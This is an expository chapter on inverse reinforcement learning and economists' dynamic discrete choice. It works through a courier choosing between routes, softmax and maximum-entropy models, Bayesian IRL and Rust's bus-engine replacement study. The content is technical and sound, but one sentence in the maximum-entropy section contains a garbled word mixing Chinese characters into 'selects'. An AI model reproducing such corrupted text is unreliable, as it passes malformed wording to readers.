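# Inferring risk aversion and hidden costs from imperfect behaviour

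## Inferring costs from behaviour: the problem and a worked case

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring the reward or cost function that explains an agent's recorded behaviour. A cost is a negative reward. Control engineers call the same task inverse optimal control. Economists study a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, in which they estimate people's preferences from their choices over time.

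Interest in the problem comes partly from engineering. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Specifying the reward is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could state how much weight each factor should get. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Arora and Doshi (2018) describe it in their survey, spares the designer this task by modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete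 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%.

Economists and psychologists want the same function, but to understand people and predict what they will do next. Inferring it is difficult because people do not choose perfectly. Someone who avoids an option may dislike something about it that the observer cannot see, dislike its uncertainty, or have chosen badly. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

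### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work models acting over time as a Markov decision process. The *state* s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a courier crossing a city, this includes the junction the courier has reached and the time of day. The *actions* a are the choices available in that state, such as which way to turn. *Transition probabilities* p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step gives a *reward* r(s, a), which for a courier in a hurry might be minus the number of minutes spent. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts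 γ² times as much.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The *return* is the discounted total of the rewards along that trajectory. Because where the courier ends up is partly random, the same policy can produce different returns. The policy's *value* V(s) is the average return from state s onwards.

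The best achievable value obeys a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states. The value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted average value of the next state. The quantity in square brackets, written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In every state, an optimal agent takes an action with the highest Q.

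This set-up causes two problems when the agent is a person. First, an optimal agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any stochastic one, but people do different things on different days in what looks like the same situation. Second, the model scores a policy by its *average* return, so the agent is indifferent between a sure total and a gamble with the same average. The model therefore leaves out risk aversion unless the modeller adds it.

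### The inverse problem and its origins

The forward problem is to find the best policy given all of these ingredients. One can solve it by guessing V, putting the guess into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, and repeating with the result. Because γ is below 1, each round shrinks the largest possible error, and the guesses converge to the true V.

In the inverse problem, the observer doesn't know the reward but has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the states an agent met and the actions it took. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates the problem into two steps. The first is to estimate the policy from the demonstrations by counting. As the record grows, the share of visits to a state on which the agent took a given action approaches that action's probability. Transition probabilities can be estimated the same way,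 provided the agent tries every action often enough. The second step, inferring the reward from the policy, is the real inverse problem, and it remains even if the observer knows the policy exactly.

Control theorists were the first to study this problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion makes a given policy optimal, and solved some simple cases. Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) became the usual starting point. Kalman asked for all the performance measures under which a given control rule is optimal, and answered only for linear systems with one control variable, a linear control rule, and costs that are quadratic in the state and the control. A stable rule of this kind is optimal for some such cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference has absolute value at least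 one at every frequency. Roughly, the feedback must never amplify the effect of variations in the system's components.

Engineers turned the idea on human beings almost at once. In a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, looked at people tracking a signal with a manual control. If the operator is performing optimally, they asked, what is the operator optimising? They took published mathematical models of human trackers and computed the quadratic cost that each one minimised. Their simplest case fits on one line. Suppose an error x dies away by itself at rate a, and the controller pushes against it with strength K. Suppose also that the cost at each moment is Q times the squared error plus the squared control effort. Then the rule is optimal when

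Q = K(K + 2a)

With a = 1 and K = 2, for instance, Q is 8, so squared error counts eight times as much as squared effort. Q is unique only because Obermayer and Muckler fixed the weight on effort at one.

In the larger models, several of the computed weights were negative, which taken literally means that the operator welcomed bigger errors. Obermayer and Muckler suggested instead that a person might be minimising something other than a quadratic cost, such as the absolute error, or might be responding to features of the signal that the fitted models left out. The instructions to subjects were also vague, so different people may have been pursuing different aims. There was generally only one subject per condition, so the estimates prove little about human tracking. The models included the operator's reaction delay, but Obermayer and Muckler dropped it because they assumed it was inadvertent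 and not part of the attempt to track well. Anyone who infers costs from human behaviour has to make a similar decision about which parts of the behaviour express what the person wants and which parts are limitations.

In the 1970s economists took up related questions, including how to recover the utility behind observed choices. The name "inverse reinforcement learning" comes from machine learning. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the general problem of determining which reward an agent is maximising, given records of what it did and sensed and a model of the physical world. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

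### What it takes for a reward to explain a policy

Ng and Russell began by characterising every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Call the policy π, and let π(s) be the action it takes in state s. Then π is optimal if and only if, in every state, the demonstrated action is at least as good as every alternative:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a

where both sides assume that the agent goes back to following π afterwards. Nothing here requires the demonstrated action to be strictly better, and ties are allowed.

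The condition takes a simpler form if the reward depends on the state alone. The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students, takes two lines. Each side of the inequality is the reward in the present state plus the discounted average value of the next state. The present reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, leaving

Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

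The demonstrated action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. For a fixed policy, these values are weighted sums of the unknown rewards, so each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one linear inequality. The rewards that explain the policy are those that satisfy every inequality.

If every reward is zero, every value is also zero, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, and the condition holds. It would also hold for any other policy, including one that sends the courier round the same block all day. Any constant reward has the same effect, since an agent who collects the same amount wherever it goes has no reason to prefer one action to another. A formally correct answer to the inverse problem can therefore be uninformative. Obermayer and Muckler had found the same problem in control theory, where any control system, even an unstable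 one, is optimal under some cost function.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they chose one that separates the demonstrated policy as widely as possible from its rivals. This rules out the zero reward, and linear programming can find the answer efficiently. They fairly described the rule as a heuristic, since it selects a reward for its convenient properties and nothing guarantees that an agent's actual reward maximises that separation. Under better assumptions, there are exact results on how much an observer can recover (see "Which costs behaviour can and cannot reveal").

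### A courier and two routes

A courier has two routes to the same address. The first always takes 40 minutes. The second takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 70 minutes with probability 0.2. Its average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes, but the courier chooses the first.

If minutes are the only cost and the courier cares about their average, the choice fails the condition above, because an average of 40 minutes is worse than 38. Some part of that description must be wrong.

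The second route may have a cost that the observer has not recorded, such as a stretch of cobbles that rattles the parcels. Let c be that cost in minutes. The first route is better if 38 + c is greater than 40, so the observer can infer from the choice only that c is more than 2. A cost of 3 minutes would explain the choice, and so would 30. A method that maximises the gap between the two routes will set c to the highest value the analyst allows.

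Or perhaps there are no cobbles and the courier is risk averse, preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. The aversion has to be strong enough that the courier accepts two extra minutes on average to avoid a one-in-five chance of a 70-minute trip.

The choice may also be a mistake. The courier may want the lowest average time but have taken the slower route through inattention, habit or misjudging the odds. A modest misjudgement would be enough. The first route looks faster if the courier believes the probability of the delay is above 0.25. At a believed probability of 0.3, for example, the second route seems to average 42 minutes.

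Which explanation is true makes no difference on the day of the choice, but it matters once the routes change. Suppose the city retimes its traffic lights and the second route now takes 38 minutes every time. A courier who minds the cobbles still counts the second route as 38 + c, which is more than 40, and stays on the first. A risk-averse courier switches, because the second route's travel time no longer varies. Suppose instead that the city paves over the cobbles and leaves the travel times as they were. Now the courier who minded the cobbles switches and the risk-averse one stays on the first route. A courier who chose the first route by mistake had reason to take the second all along, and what this courier does next depends on the kind of mistake. Inattention may pass by tomorrow, but a false belief about delays lasts until something corrects it.

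Advice depends on the explanation too. A dispatcher who sends the courier down the second route helps a courier who had misjudged the odds, but makes things worse for one who dislikes the gamble or the cobbles. A single choice cannot show which explanation is right. Narrowing down the explanations takes further choices, picked so that the explanations imply different behaviour ("Telling costs, risk aversion and mistakes apart").

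### Copying the behaviour instead

One could avoid all this by ignoring costs and copying what the courier does, which researchers call imitation learning or behavioural cloning. This method takes recorded pairs of states and actions and fits a rule that predicts the action from the state. Rawat and Rust point out that this does not require assuming the actions were optimal, which is an advantage when people make mistakes.

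However, the copy works only in situations like those in the record. One program that Abbeel and Ng tested against their own method repeats the expert's action in any state where the expert was observed, and picks an action at random in any other. Blindly following an expert's trajectory would not work on a highway, because the pattern of traffic is different every time. A copier learns "take the first route" from the courier's record, but this rule gives no guidance if the city closes that route or opens a third.

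Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour may break under a new policy. Cao and colleagues conclude that, in IRL, finding some reward that fits the behaviour is not enough to predict actions in a changed environment, and that the analyst may need the specific reward the agent faces. Rawat and Rust describe a Danish case in which inferred preferences were used to make such a prediction. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other rates, a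 forecast that is only as good as the estimated preferences. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

Some methods called IRL stop short of this. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the middle lane or having just hit another car. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose average discounted feature totals are close to the expert's. If they are, the two policies earn nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are. The algorithm can therefore perform about as well as the expert without finding those weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may not find them. Their guarantee compares two policies within a single environment. A program that matched the courier's feature totals would take the 40-minute route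 today, but the match alone would not determine what it should do once the other route was certain to take 38 minutes.

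## Softmax policies and the reasons for using them

Suppose the observer now has a hundred days of the courier's choices. The courier took the first route, which always takes 40 minutes, on 27 days and the second, which averages 38 minutes, on 73. Suppose also that the courier really cares only about average travel time.

An observer who assumes perfect optimisation cannot reach that conclusion. Observers usually compare cost functions by likelihood, the probability that an agent with those costs would have produced the record. They calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. An optimal agent who minds only average minutes takes the 40-minute route with probability zero, so a single such choice in a hundred would make the whole product zero and rule out the true cost function.

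The only cost functions that remain are those that make every recorded choice optimal. If the second route has a hidden cost of c minutes, both routes can be optimal only if their total costs are equal, so c must be exactly 2. The observer would infer the same value if the courier had taken the first route on 3 days, or on 97. In larger problems, the only remaining cost functions may be degenerate ones, such as a cost of zero everywhere.

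*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. If only mileage mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine once it reached a set mileage. But in one group of 37 buses of the same 1975 model, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from about 121,000 to 387,000, a spread that no single cut-off can produce.

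Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, used a simulated helicopter to show the practical harm of assuming that demonstrations are optimal. They recorded five flights of 100 steps from an optimal hovering controller with noise added to its actions. No cost function made those flights optimal. An earlier method, which looks for costs under which the demonstrations are clearly better than every alternative, learned costs that led to poor flying. Their method, which allows for imperfect actions, learned costs that led to flying at least as good as the demonstrations. The test suited their method because the added errors were random.

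### The formula and its two equations

Most methods now give every action some probability, and give better actions more. The standard choice is the softmax policy:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. The log odds of choosing one action over another are β times the difference in their values.

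A risk-neutral courier with β = 0.5 per minute values the first route at −40 and the second at −38, so the odds of taking the first are exp(−0.5 × 2), or about 0.37 to 1, which is a probability of 27%. At β = 0.1 the probability would be 45%, and at β = 2 it would be less than 2%. As β goes to 0, the split approaches 50–50, and the courier's choices carry no information about costs. As β goes to infinity, the courier always takes the faster route, and the zero-probability problem returns.

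β has units, so 0.5 per minute is the same as 30 per hour. Doubling every cost and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which means that a β of 0.5 describes a careful or a careless agent only relative to the scale of the costs.

When choices come in sequence, the value of an action depends on later choices, and those are noisy too. The soft Bellman equations take this into account:

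Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

The first equation has the same form as before. The second replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smooth version. This soft maximum is never below the largest Q and exceeds it by at most (1/β) times the logarithm of the number of actions, so the excess shrinks to zero as β grows. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that repeated substitution converges to a unique solution, as it does for the ordinary equation.

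For the courier, V is −37.37, which implies a shorter trip than the better route's average of 38 minutes. The courier sometimes takes the slower route, so the true average is 38.54 minutes. The soft value therefore includes a credit of 1.16 minutes that does not correspond to any travel time saved. The source of this credit depends on why the courier's choices look random, and it differs across the three standard derivations of the formula.

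### Facts the observer cannot see

The oldest derivation goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people draw a random value for each option and pick the option with the highest value. Economists developed this into the random utility model. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys that model.

In this model the agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The agent sees the shock ε(a), such as a parade on the second route this morning, but the observer does not. We assume that the shocks are independent and that each follows a Gumbel, or extreme-value, distribution, so that a shock is below x with probability exp(−e^(−βx)). Adding the same constant to every shock to make their mean zero does not change the agent's choice.

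The total value of action a is then below x with probability exp(−e^(−β(x − Q(s, a)))). Multiplying over all the actions gives the probability that even the best of them is below x:

exp(−S e^(−βx)), where S = Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by (1/β) log S. If the shocks have mean zero, the best action is worth (1/β) log S on average, which is the soft value V(s).

The agent chooses action a if that action's total is some value x and every other total is lower. The density of this event at x is exp(β Q(s, a)) × β e^(−βx) exp(−S e^(−βx)). Integrating over all x gives the probability of choosing a, exp(β Q(s, a)) / S, which is the softmax formula.

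Rust extended the argument to sequences of choices by letting fresh shocks arrive each period. An agent who looks ahead knows it will see the next shocks before choosing, so it values the next state at the value of the best option there, averaged over the shocks, which is V. In Zurcher's case the shocks stand for whatever he knew about a bus besides its mileage, such as which component had just failed. Rust's working hypothesis was that Zurcher behaved optimally given everything he could see.

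The same interpretation explains the courier's credit. With β = 0.5, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 2.6 minutes. The courier takes the first route on days when something favours it, and that route's shock then averages 2.63 minutes. On the other days, the second route's shock averages 0.63 minutes. Weighting these averages by how often the courier takes each route gives the credit of 1.16 minutes.

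McFadden notes that independent shocks with a common distribution produce the softmax formula only if that distribution is extreme-value. Normally distributed shocks would be just as plausible but give no simple formula. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the extreme-value assumption is restrictive and that economists make it largely because it saves so much computation.

McFadden also points out that one person whose tastes are redrawn at random for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different, fixed tastes. If the record pools many couriers making one trip each, a 27% share for the first route could mean that all of them waver between routes or that 27% of them firmly prefer the first.

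### The observer's ignorance

The second derivation uses the principle of maximum entropy and involves no claim about how the agent thinks. Abbeel and Ng had looked for a policy with the same average feature totals as the expert, but many policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the principle to choose among them. It选择s the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, among those that fit the known facts. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and choosing the most spread-out one avoids assuming anything beyond those facts.

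Suppose the observer knows the average time mᵢ of each route and the courier's overall average M. The task is to maximise −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ subject to Σ pᵢmᵢ = M and Σ pᵢ = 1. Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and η to the second, and set the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + θmᵢ + η = 0

So pᵢ is proportional to exp(θmᵢ), which is softmax again. The multiplier θ, which now includes β, acts as the reward for each extra minute and is −0.5 for the courier's record. With two routes, the average alone determines the split, so maximising entropy adds nothing. With three or more, many splits give the same average, and maximising entropy singles one out.

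In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied this to whole paths through a road network, where each turn takes the driver where they expect. They had only an approximation for actions with random outcomes. The 2010 paper replaced it with *causal entropy*, which adds up the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows at the time. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. This amounts to a hidden attitude to risk (see "How choice noise distorts estimates of risk aversion").

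The same method solves the causal problem. Setting the derivative with respect to each action probability to zero gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q(s, a) is the weighted features at the current step plus the expected sum of the weighted features and −log π terms over all later steps, and V(s) is a normalising term. Q and V satisfy the soft Bellman equations with β = 1.

Ziebart and colleagues also justified this choice by how well it predicts. If a forecaster is scored by −log of the probability it gave to what the agent actually did, the maximum causal entropy policy has the lowest worst-case score of any forecast, where the worst case ranges over every kind of behaviour with the observed feature averages. This guarantee covers only prediction, so θ may still not be what the agent cares about, particularly if the analyst has left out a feature that matters.

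### An agent that is paid to randomise

In the third derivation the agent randomises on purpose, because its objective includes a bonus for entropy. It maximises the average of

Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + (1/β) H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

where H is the entropy of its action probabilities in that state. In a single state, the agent picks probabilities q to maximise Σ q(a)Q(s, a) + (1/β)H(q). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, makes q(a) proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Substituting this back gives V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)).

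The courier now loses an average of 0.54 minutes by mixing the routes but receives an entropy bonus worth 1.16 minutes, for a net gain of 0.63 minutes (figures are rounded). The bonus equals the 1.16 minutes gained from favourable shocks under random utility.

The entropy bonus has a clear purpose in a program that learns by trial and error, because the program has to keep trying every action and the bonus ensures that it does. The case for people is weaker, and Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They point to one possible answer from Matějka and McKay (2015), in which learning about the options takes effort and entropy measures that effort. This leads to softmax choice, but only for a single decision. Extending the result to sequences of decisions would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

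A related idea is that deciding takes effort. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes an agent that is penalised for departing from a default policy, with a penalty that reflects the complexity of the decision. If the default is to choose evenly at random, this is equivalent to the entropy bonus, apart from a constant. If the default is a habit, each action's softmax weight is multiplied by the probability of that action under the habit. At β = 0.5, a courier whose habit is to take the first route four days in five would still take it about 60% of the time.

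### Whether the slow route is a mistake

Kang proves that extreme-value shocks and an entropy bonus, with matching constants, produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so more data of the same kind cannot show which one generated the behaviour. Still others read the softmax formula as a model of error. Gleave and Toyer, for instance, say that the entropy bonus lets an algorithm treat inferior actions as random mistakes, so that no record of behaviour has zero probability.

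The difference matters to a dispatcher deciding whether to order the courier to take the second route every day. The calculations below use β = 0.5 and the same 27% share.

| What the randomness stands for | Is taking the slow route suboptimal? | Effect of the order on the courier, per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only the courier sees | No | Loses 0.63 minutes |
| The observer's ignorance | The model is silent | Unknown |
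| A taste for randomising | Only if the taste does not count | Loses 0.63 minutes |
| Effort saved by not deciding carefully | Only if the effort does not count | Gains 0.76 minutes |
| Random error | Yes | Gains 0.54 minutes |

If choosing takes effort, the gain is 0.54 minutes of travel plus the 0.22 minutes' worth of effort that the courier no longer spends on choosing. The losses arise because the order removes either the freedom to respond to the day's conditions or the variety itself.

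An analyst who attributes imperfect choices to random error must also decide how the agent values its future choices in a sequence. The soft Bellman equations add a bonus for every future choice, which is odd if those choices are errors. Bayesian IRL, a method from 2007, instead applied the softmax formula to ordinary Q values, which assumes that the agent plans as if it will choose perfectly from then on, but makes errors when it acts.

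An example from Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 shows the difference. Three equally good paths lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road and then fork. With ordinary Q values, the two roads out of A are equally good, so the agent takes the lone path 50% of the time and each of the others 25%. With soft values, the fork adds (1/β) log 2 to the value of the shared road, and the agent takes each path a third of the time. These probabilities don't depend on β, so even as β goes to 0, the agent takes the shared road two thirds of the time instead of choosing evenly between the two roads.

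Ziebart and colleagues considered the 50–25–25 split a defect because equally good paths should be equally likely. They compared the two models on GPS records of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 7,403 trips that had not been used to fit either model. The path model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 50% for the model with ordinary Q values. The difference is small but statistically significant.

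McFadden, however, gives an example where the right split is 50–25–25. People who are evenly divided between a bicycle and a pony are then offered a second bicycle in another colour. About half should still choose the pony, but softmax predicts a third for each option. This happens because softmax keeps the odds between any two options the same whatever else is on offer, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. The same problem can arise with routes. If two of the paths from A to B differ by a single block, a driver may well think of them as one. If the courier's map lists the second route twice because it has two parallel lanes, the predicted share of the first route falls from 27% to 16%, although the city has not changed.

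### Errors that ignore the stakes

In a simpler model of error, the agent takes the best action with a fixed probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Programmers use this rule, called ε-greedy, to make learning programs explore. With ε = 0.27, the rule fits the courier's hundred days exactly as well as softmax does.

The two models' predictions differ more as the stakes rise. If the inferior route were 10 minutes slower instead of 2, softmax would predict that the courier takes it on 0.7% of trips, and at 30 minutes slower, about once in three million trips. The fixed-rate model predicts 27% however large the delay. Softmax is more believable for deliberate choices, since people tend to notice a large loss, but it can be worse for lapses of attention. Under softmax, one absent-minded 30-minute detour lowers the log-likelihood by 15, over eleven times as much as a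 2-minute one, and an estimator may distort the inferred costs to reduce that penalty. A fixed-rate model penalises the two detours equally.

An observer who assumes a softmax policy can also learn more from the same record. Suppose a courier takes the first route, which takes 40 minutes, on 60 days in 100. The second takes 38 minutes, but the observer suspects that its cobbles add a hidden cost equivalent to c minutes. If the observer assumes a fixed error rate below one half, the record again shows only that c is more than 2. Under softmax, the log odds of 60 to 40 must equal β × (38 + c − 40), so c is about 2.8 if β = 0.5 and about 6.1 if β = 0.1.

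## Estimating cost parameters from noisy demonstrations

The calculation about the cobbles had one unknown, so the observer could solve for it directly. Most problems have several unknown costs, and the agent's current choice depends on the costs it expects later. The observer usually has no formula for the costs in that case and has to search for them. The observer guesses the costs, works out how an agent with those costs would behave, compares the result with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the guess.

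### Maximum-entropy IRL, one step at a time

Suppose each step's cost is a weighted sum of known features, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and the reward is minus that cost. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights, so we set β to 1 and let each weight stand for its original value times β.

On a new map, a courier can ride from the depot to an address in 10 minutes by the ring road, or ride 4 minutes to the market square and then choose between a cobbled lane (4 minutes, with 1 km of cobbles) and a paved street (5 minutes). The features are travel time in minutes and distance on cobbles in kilometres. Over 100 trips, the courier takes the ring road 30 times, the lane 30 times and the street 40 times, so the average trip takes 9.00 minutes and crosses 0.30 km of cobbles. The trips are short, so there is no need to discount later costs.

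*Guess the weights.* Start with 0.5 per minute and 0 per kilometre of cobbles.

*Solving the soft Bellman equations* starts at the address and works backwards. At the square, the lane is worth −2.0 and the street −2.5, so the soft value of the square is log(e^−2.0 + e^−2.5) = −1.53. At the depot, the ring road is worth −5.0 and the road to the square is worth −2.0 − 1.53 = −3.53. The softmax formula then gives the courier an 18.6% probability of taking the ring road from the depot and, once at the square, a 62.2% probability of taking the lane.

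Following this policy forwards from the depot gives the *expected feature counts*. The courier reaches the square on 81.4% of trips, so it takes the lane on 0.814 × 0.622, or 50.6%, of all trips and the street on 30.7%. The average trip under the guessed weights takes 8.68 minutes and crosses 0.506 km of cobbles.

*Move the weights by the gap.* The real courier spends more time and crosses fewer cobbles than the guess implies, so the weight on minutes is too high and the weight on cobbles too low. The update is

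new weight = old weight + step size × (expected count − observed count)

With a step size of 0.5, the weight on minutes becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (8.68 − 9.00) = 0.340, and the weight on cobbles becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.506 − 0.300) = 0.103.

| Route | Minutes | Cobbles (km) | Share under first guess | Share after one update | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 10 | 0 | 18.6% | 23.9% | 30% |
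| Cobbled lane | 8 | 1 | 50.6% | 42.5% | 30% |
| Paved street | 9 | 0 | 30.7% | 33.6% | 40% |

The log-likelihood of the hundred trips rises from −118.0 to −112.3, and the highest possible value is −108.9. Further updates bring the weights to 0.288 per minute and 0.575 per kilometre, so the courier treats a kilometre of cobbles as equivalent to two more minutes of travel. The predicted shares then match the record exactly, but only because two weights can fit three shares. On a larger map with the same two features, the fitted model would match the average minutes and cobbles but could still mispredict individual routes.

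### Why the gap is the right direction

The update climbs the log-likelihood by its steepest route. To see why, recall that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the log-likelihood of a trip is the sum of Q − V over its steps. Write ∇ for the derivatives with respect to the weights. Differentiating the two soft Bellman equations without a discount gives

∇Q(s, a) = −f(s, a) + E[∇V(s′)]

∇V(s) = Σ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

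The softmax probabilities appear in the second line because they are the derivatives of the soft maximum. If we substitute each line into the other repeatedly until the trip ends, we find that ∇V(s) is minus the expected total of the features the agent collects from s onwards.

In the sum of ∇Q − ∇V along the recorded trip, the ∇V(s′) inside each step's ∇Q cancels the −∇V of the next step. This leaves the expected feature count, which is −∇V at the starting point, minus the recorded feature count. If chance affects the next state, the cancellation is exact only on average over many trips.

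The likelihood stops increasing when the expected counts match the observed counts. The maximum-entropy derivation starts from this same constraint, so, as Rawat and Rust point out, maximising entropy under it gives the same answer as maximising the softmax likelihood.

The method needs a complete list of states and their transition probabilities, and it solves the whole decision problem again for every update. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method for robots with continuous movements, avoids much of this work by estimating the expected counts from sampled trajectories and improving the policy only slightly between updates. It represents the cost with a neural network.

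### A distribution over rewards

The search above ends with one set of weights and no indication of how far to trust it. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over reward functions. The analyst starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward was before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives

P(reward | record) ∝ P(reward) × Π exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

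where the product runs over the recorded choices and Q is the ordinary value, not the soft one.

There are too many reward functions to list, so a program samples them. At each step, it changes the current reward function slightly, solves the decision problem again, and compares the new function's posterior probability with the current one's. If the new function is more probable, the program switches to it. Otherwise, it switches with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the current one. After many steps, the number of steps spent at each reward function is proportional to that function's posterior probability.

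Sampling is unnecessary when there is only one unknown. The courier, for example, chooses between a 40-minute route and a 38-minute route with a hidden cost of c minutes. If β is 0.5 and all values of c, including negative ones, are equally plausible beforehand, then after the courier takes the 40-minute route on 6 of 10 days, there is a 95% probability that c is between about 0.3 and 5.7 minutes. If the courier takes it on 60 of 100 days, the range is 2.0 to 3.6 minutes. A dispatcher deciding whether to pave the cobbles would want to know which range applies. Both are calculated as if β were known (see "Learning human preferences when the model of error is wrong").

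The prior also reveals assumptions that other methods leave implicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's rule of separating the demonstrated policy from other policies picks the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. Anyone who uses that rule in effect assumes that most states carry no reward.

### What it cost to run a bus

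Economists had been estimating costs by likelihood for two decades by then. In Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, the state is an engine's mileage since its last replacement, counted in steps of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine, at an operating cost of θ per step of mileage, or pays a replacement cost RC and starts again from zero. Rust first counted how often a bus's mileage rose by no steps, one step or two in a month, which gave the transition probabilities. The two values are then

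Q(x, keep) = −θx + γE[V(x + j)]

Q(x, replace) = −RC + γE[V(j)]

where x is the mileage and j is the random number of steps the bus covers that month.

Rust's *nested fixed-point algorithm* has two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for trial values of θ and RC, and the outer loop changes those values to raise the likelihood. Maximum-entropy IRL has the same structure and uses the forward pass to compute the direction of the outer loop's update.

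Using a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, Rust estimated RC at about 10.1 and θ at about 0.0023 for the 37 buses described earlier. Because β is 1, the noise sets the units, and only the ratio of the two costs has a direct meaning. An engine with 200,000 miles costs 0.092 more to run each month than a new one, less than 1% of the cost of replacing it. At that rate, a replacement takes about nine years to pay for itself. The unobserved shocks have a standard deviation of 1.28, many times the monthly cost of high mileage, which is how the model accounts for the wide spread of replacement mileages. Converting these estimates to dollars requires one price from outside the model, such as the garage's bill for an engine.

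Rust also fitted a version in which Zurcher ignores the future. The estimated θ was then about 31 times as large, because only a large saving this month could justify paying for a new engine. The fit was only slightly worse for these 37 buses. The estimated cost of mileage therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the analyst assumes Zurcher looked.

### Reading the future from the record

The inner loop takes a lot of computation. Rawat and Rust note that each round of the usual fast solver takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided this computation with the *conditional-choice-probability estimator*, which uses the agent's recorded behaviour to estimate the value of future outcomes.

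The analyst first estimates from the data how often Zurcher replaces an engine at each mileage. Assuming he keeps behaving that way, the analyst then calculates the discounted totals of mileage cost and replacements for a bus from its current mileage onward. These totals multiply θ and RC but do not depend on them, so the analyst computes them only once. The same frequencies give the value of the unobserved shocks. With extreme-value shocks, the average shock on an action the agent has chosen is −(1/β) log π(a | s), the formula that gave 2.63 minutes for the courier's slow route.

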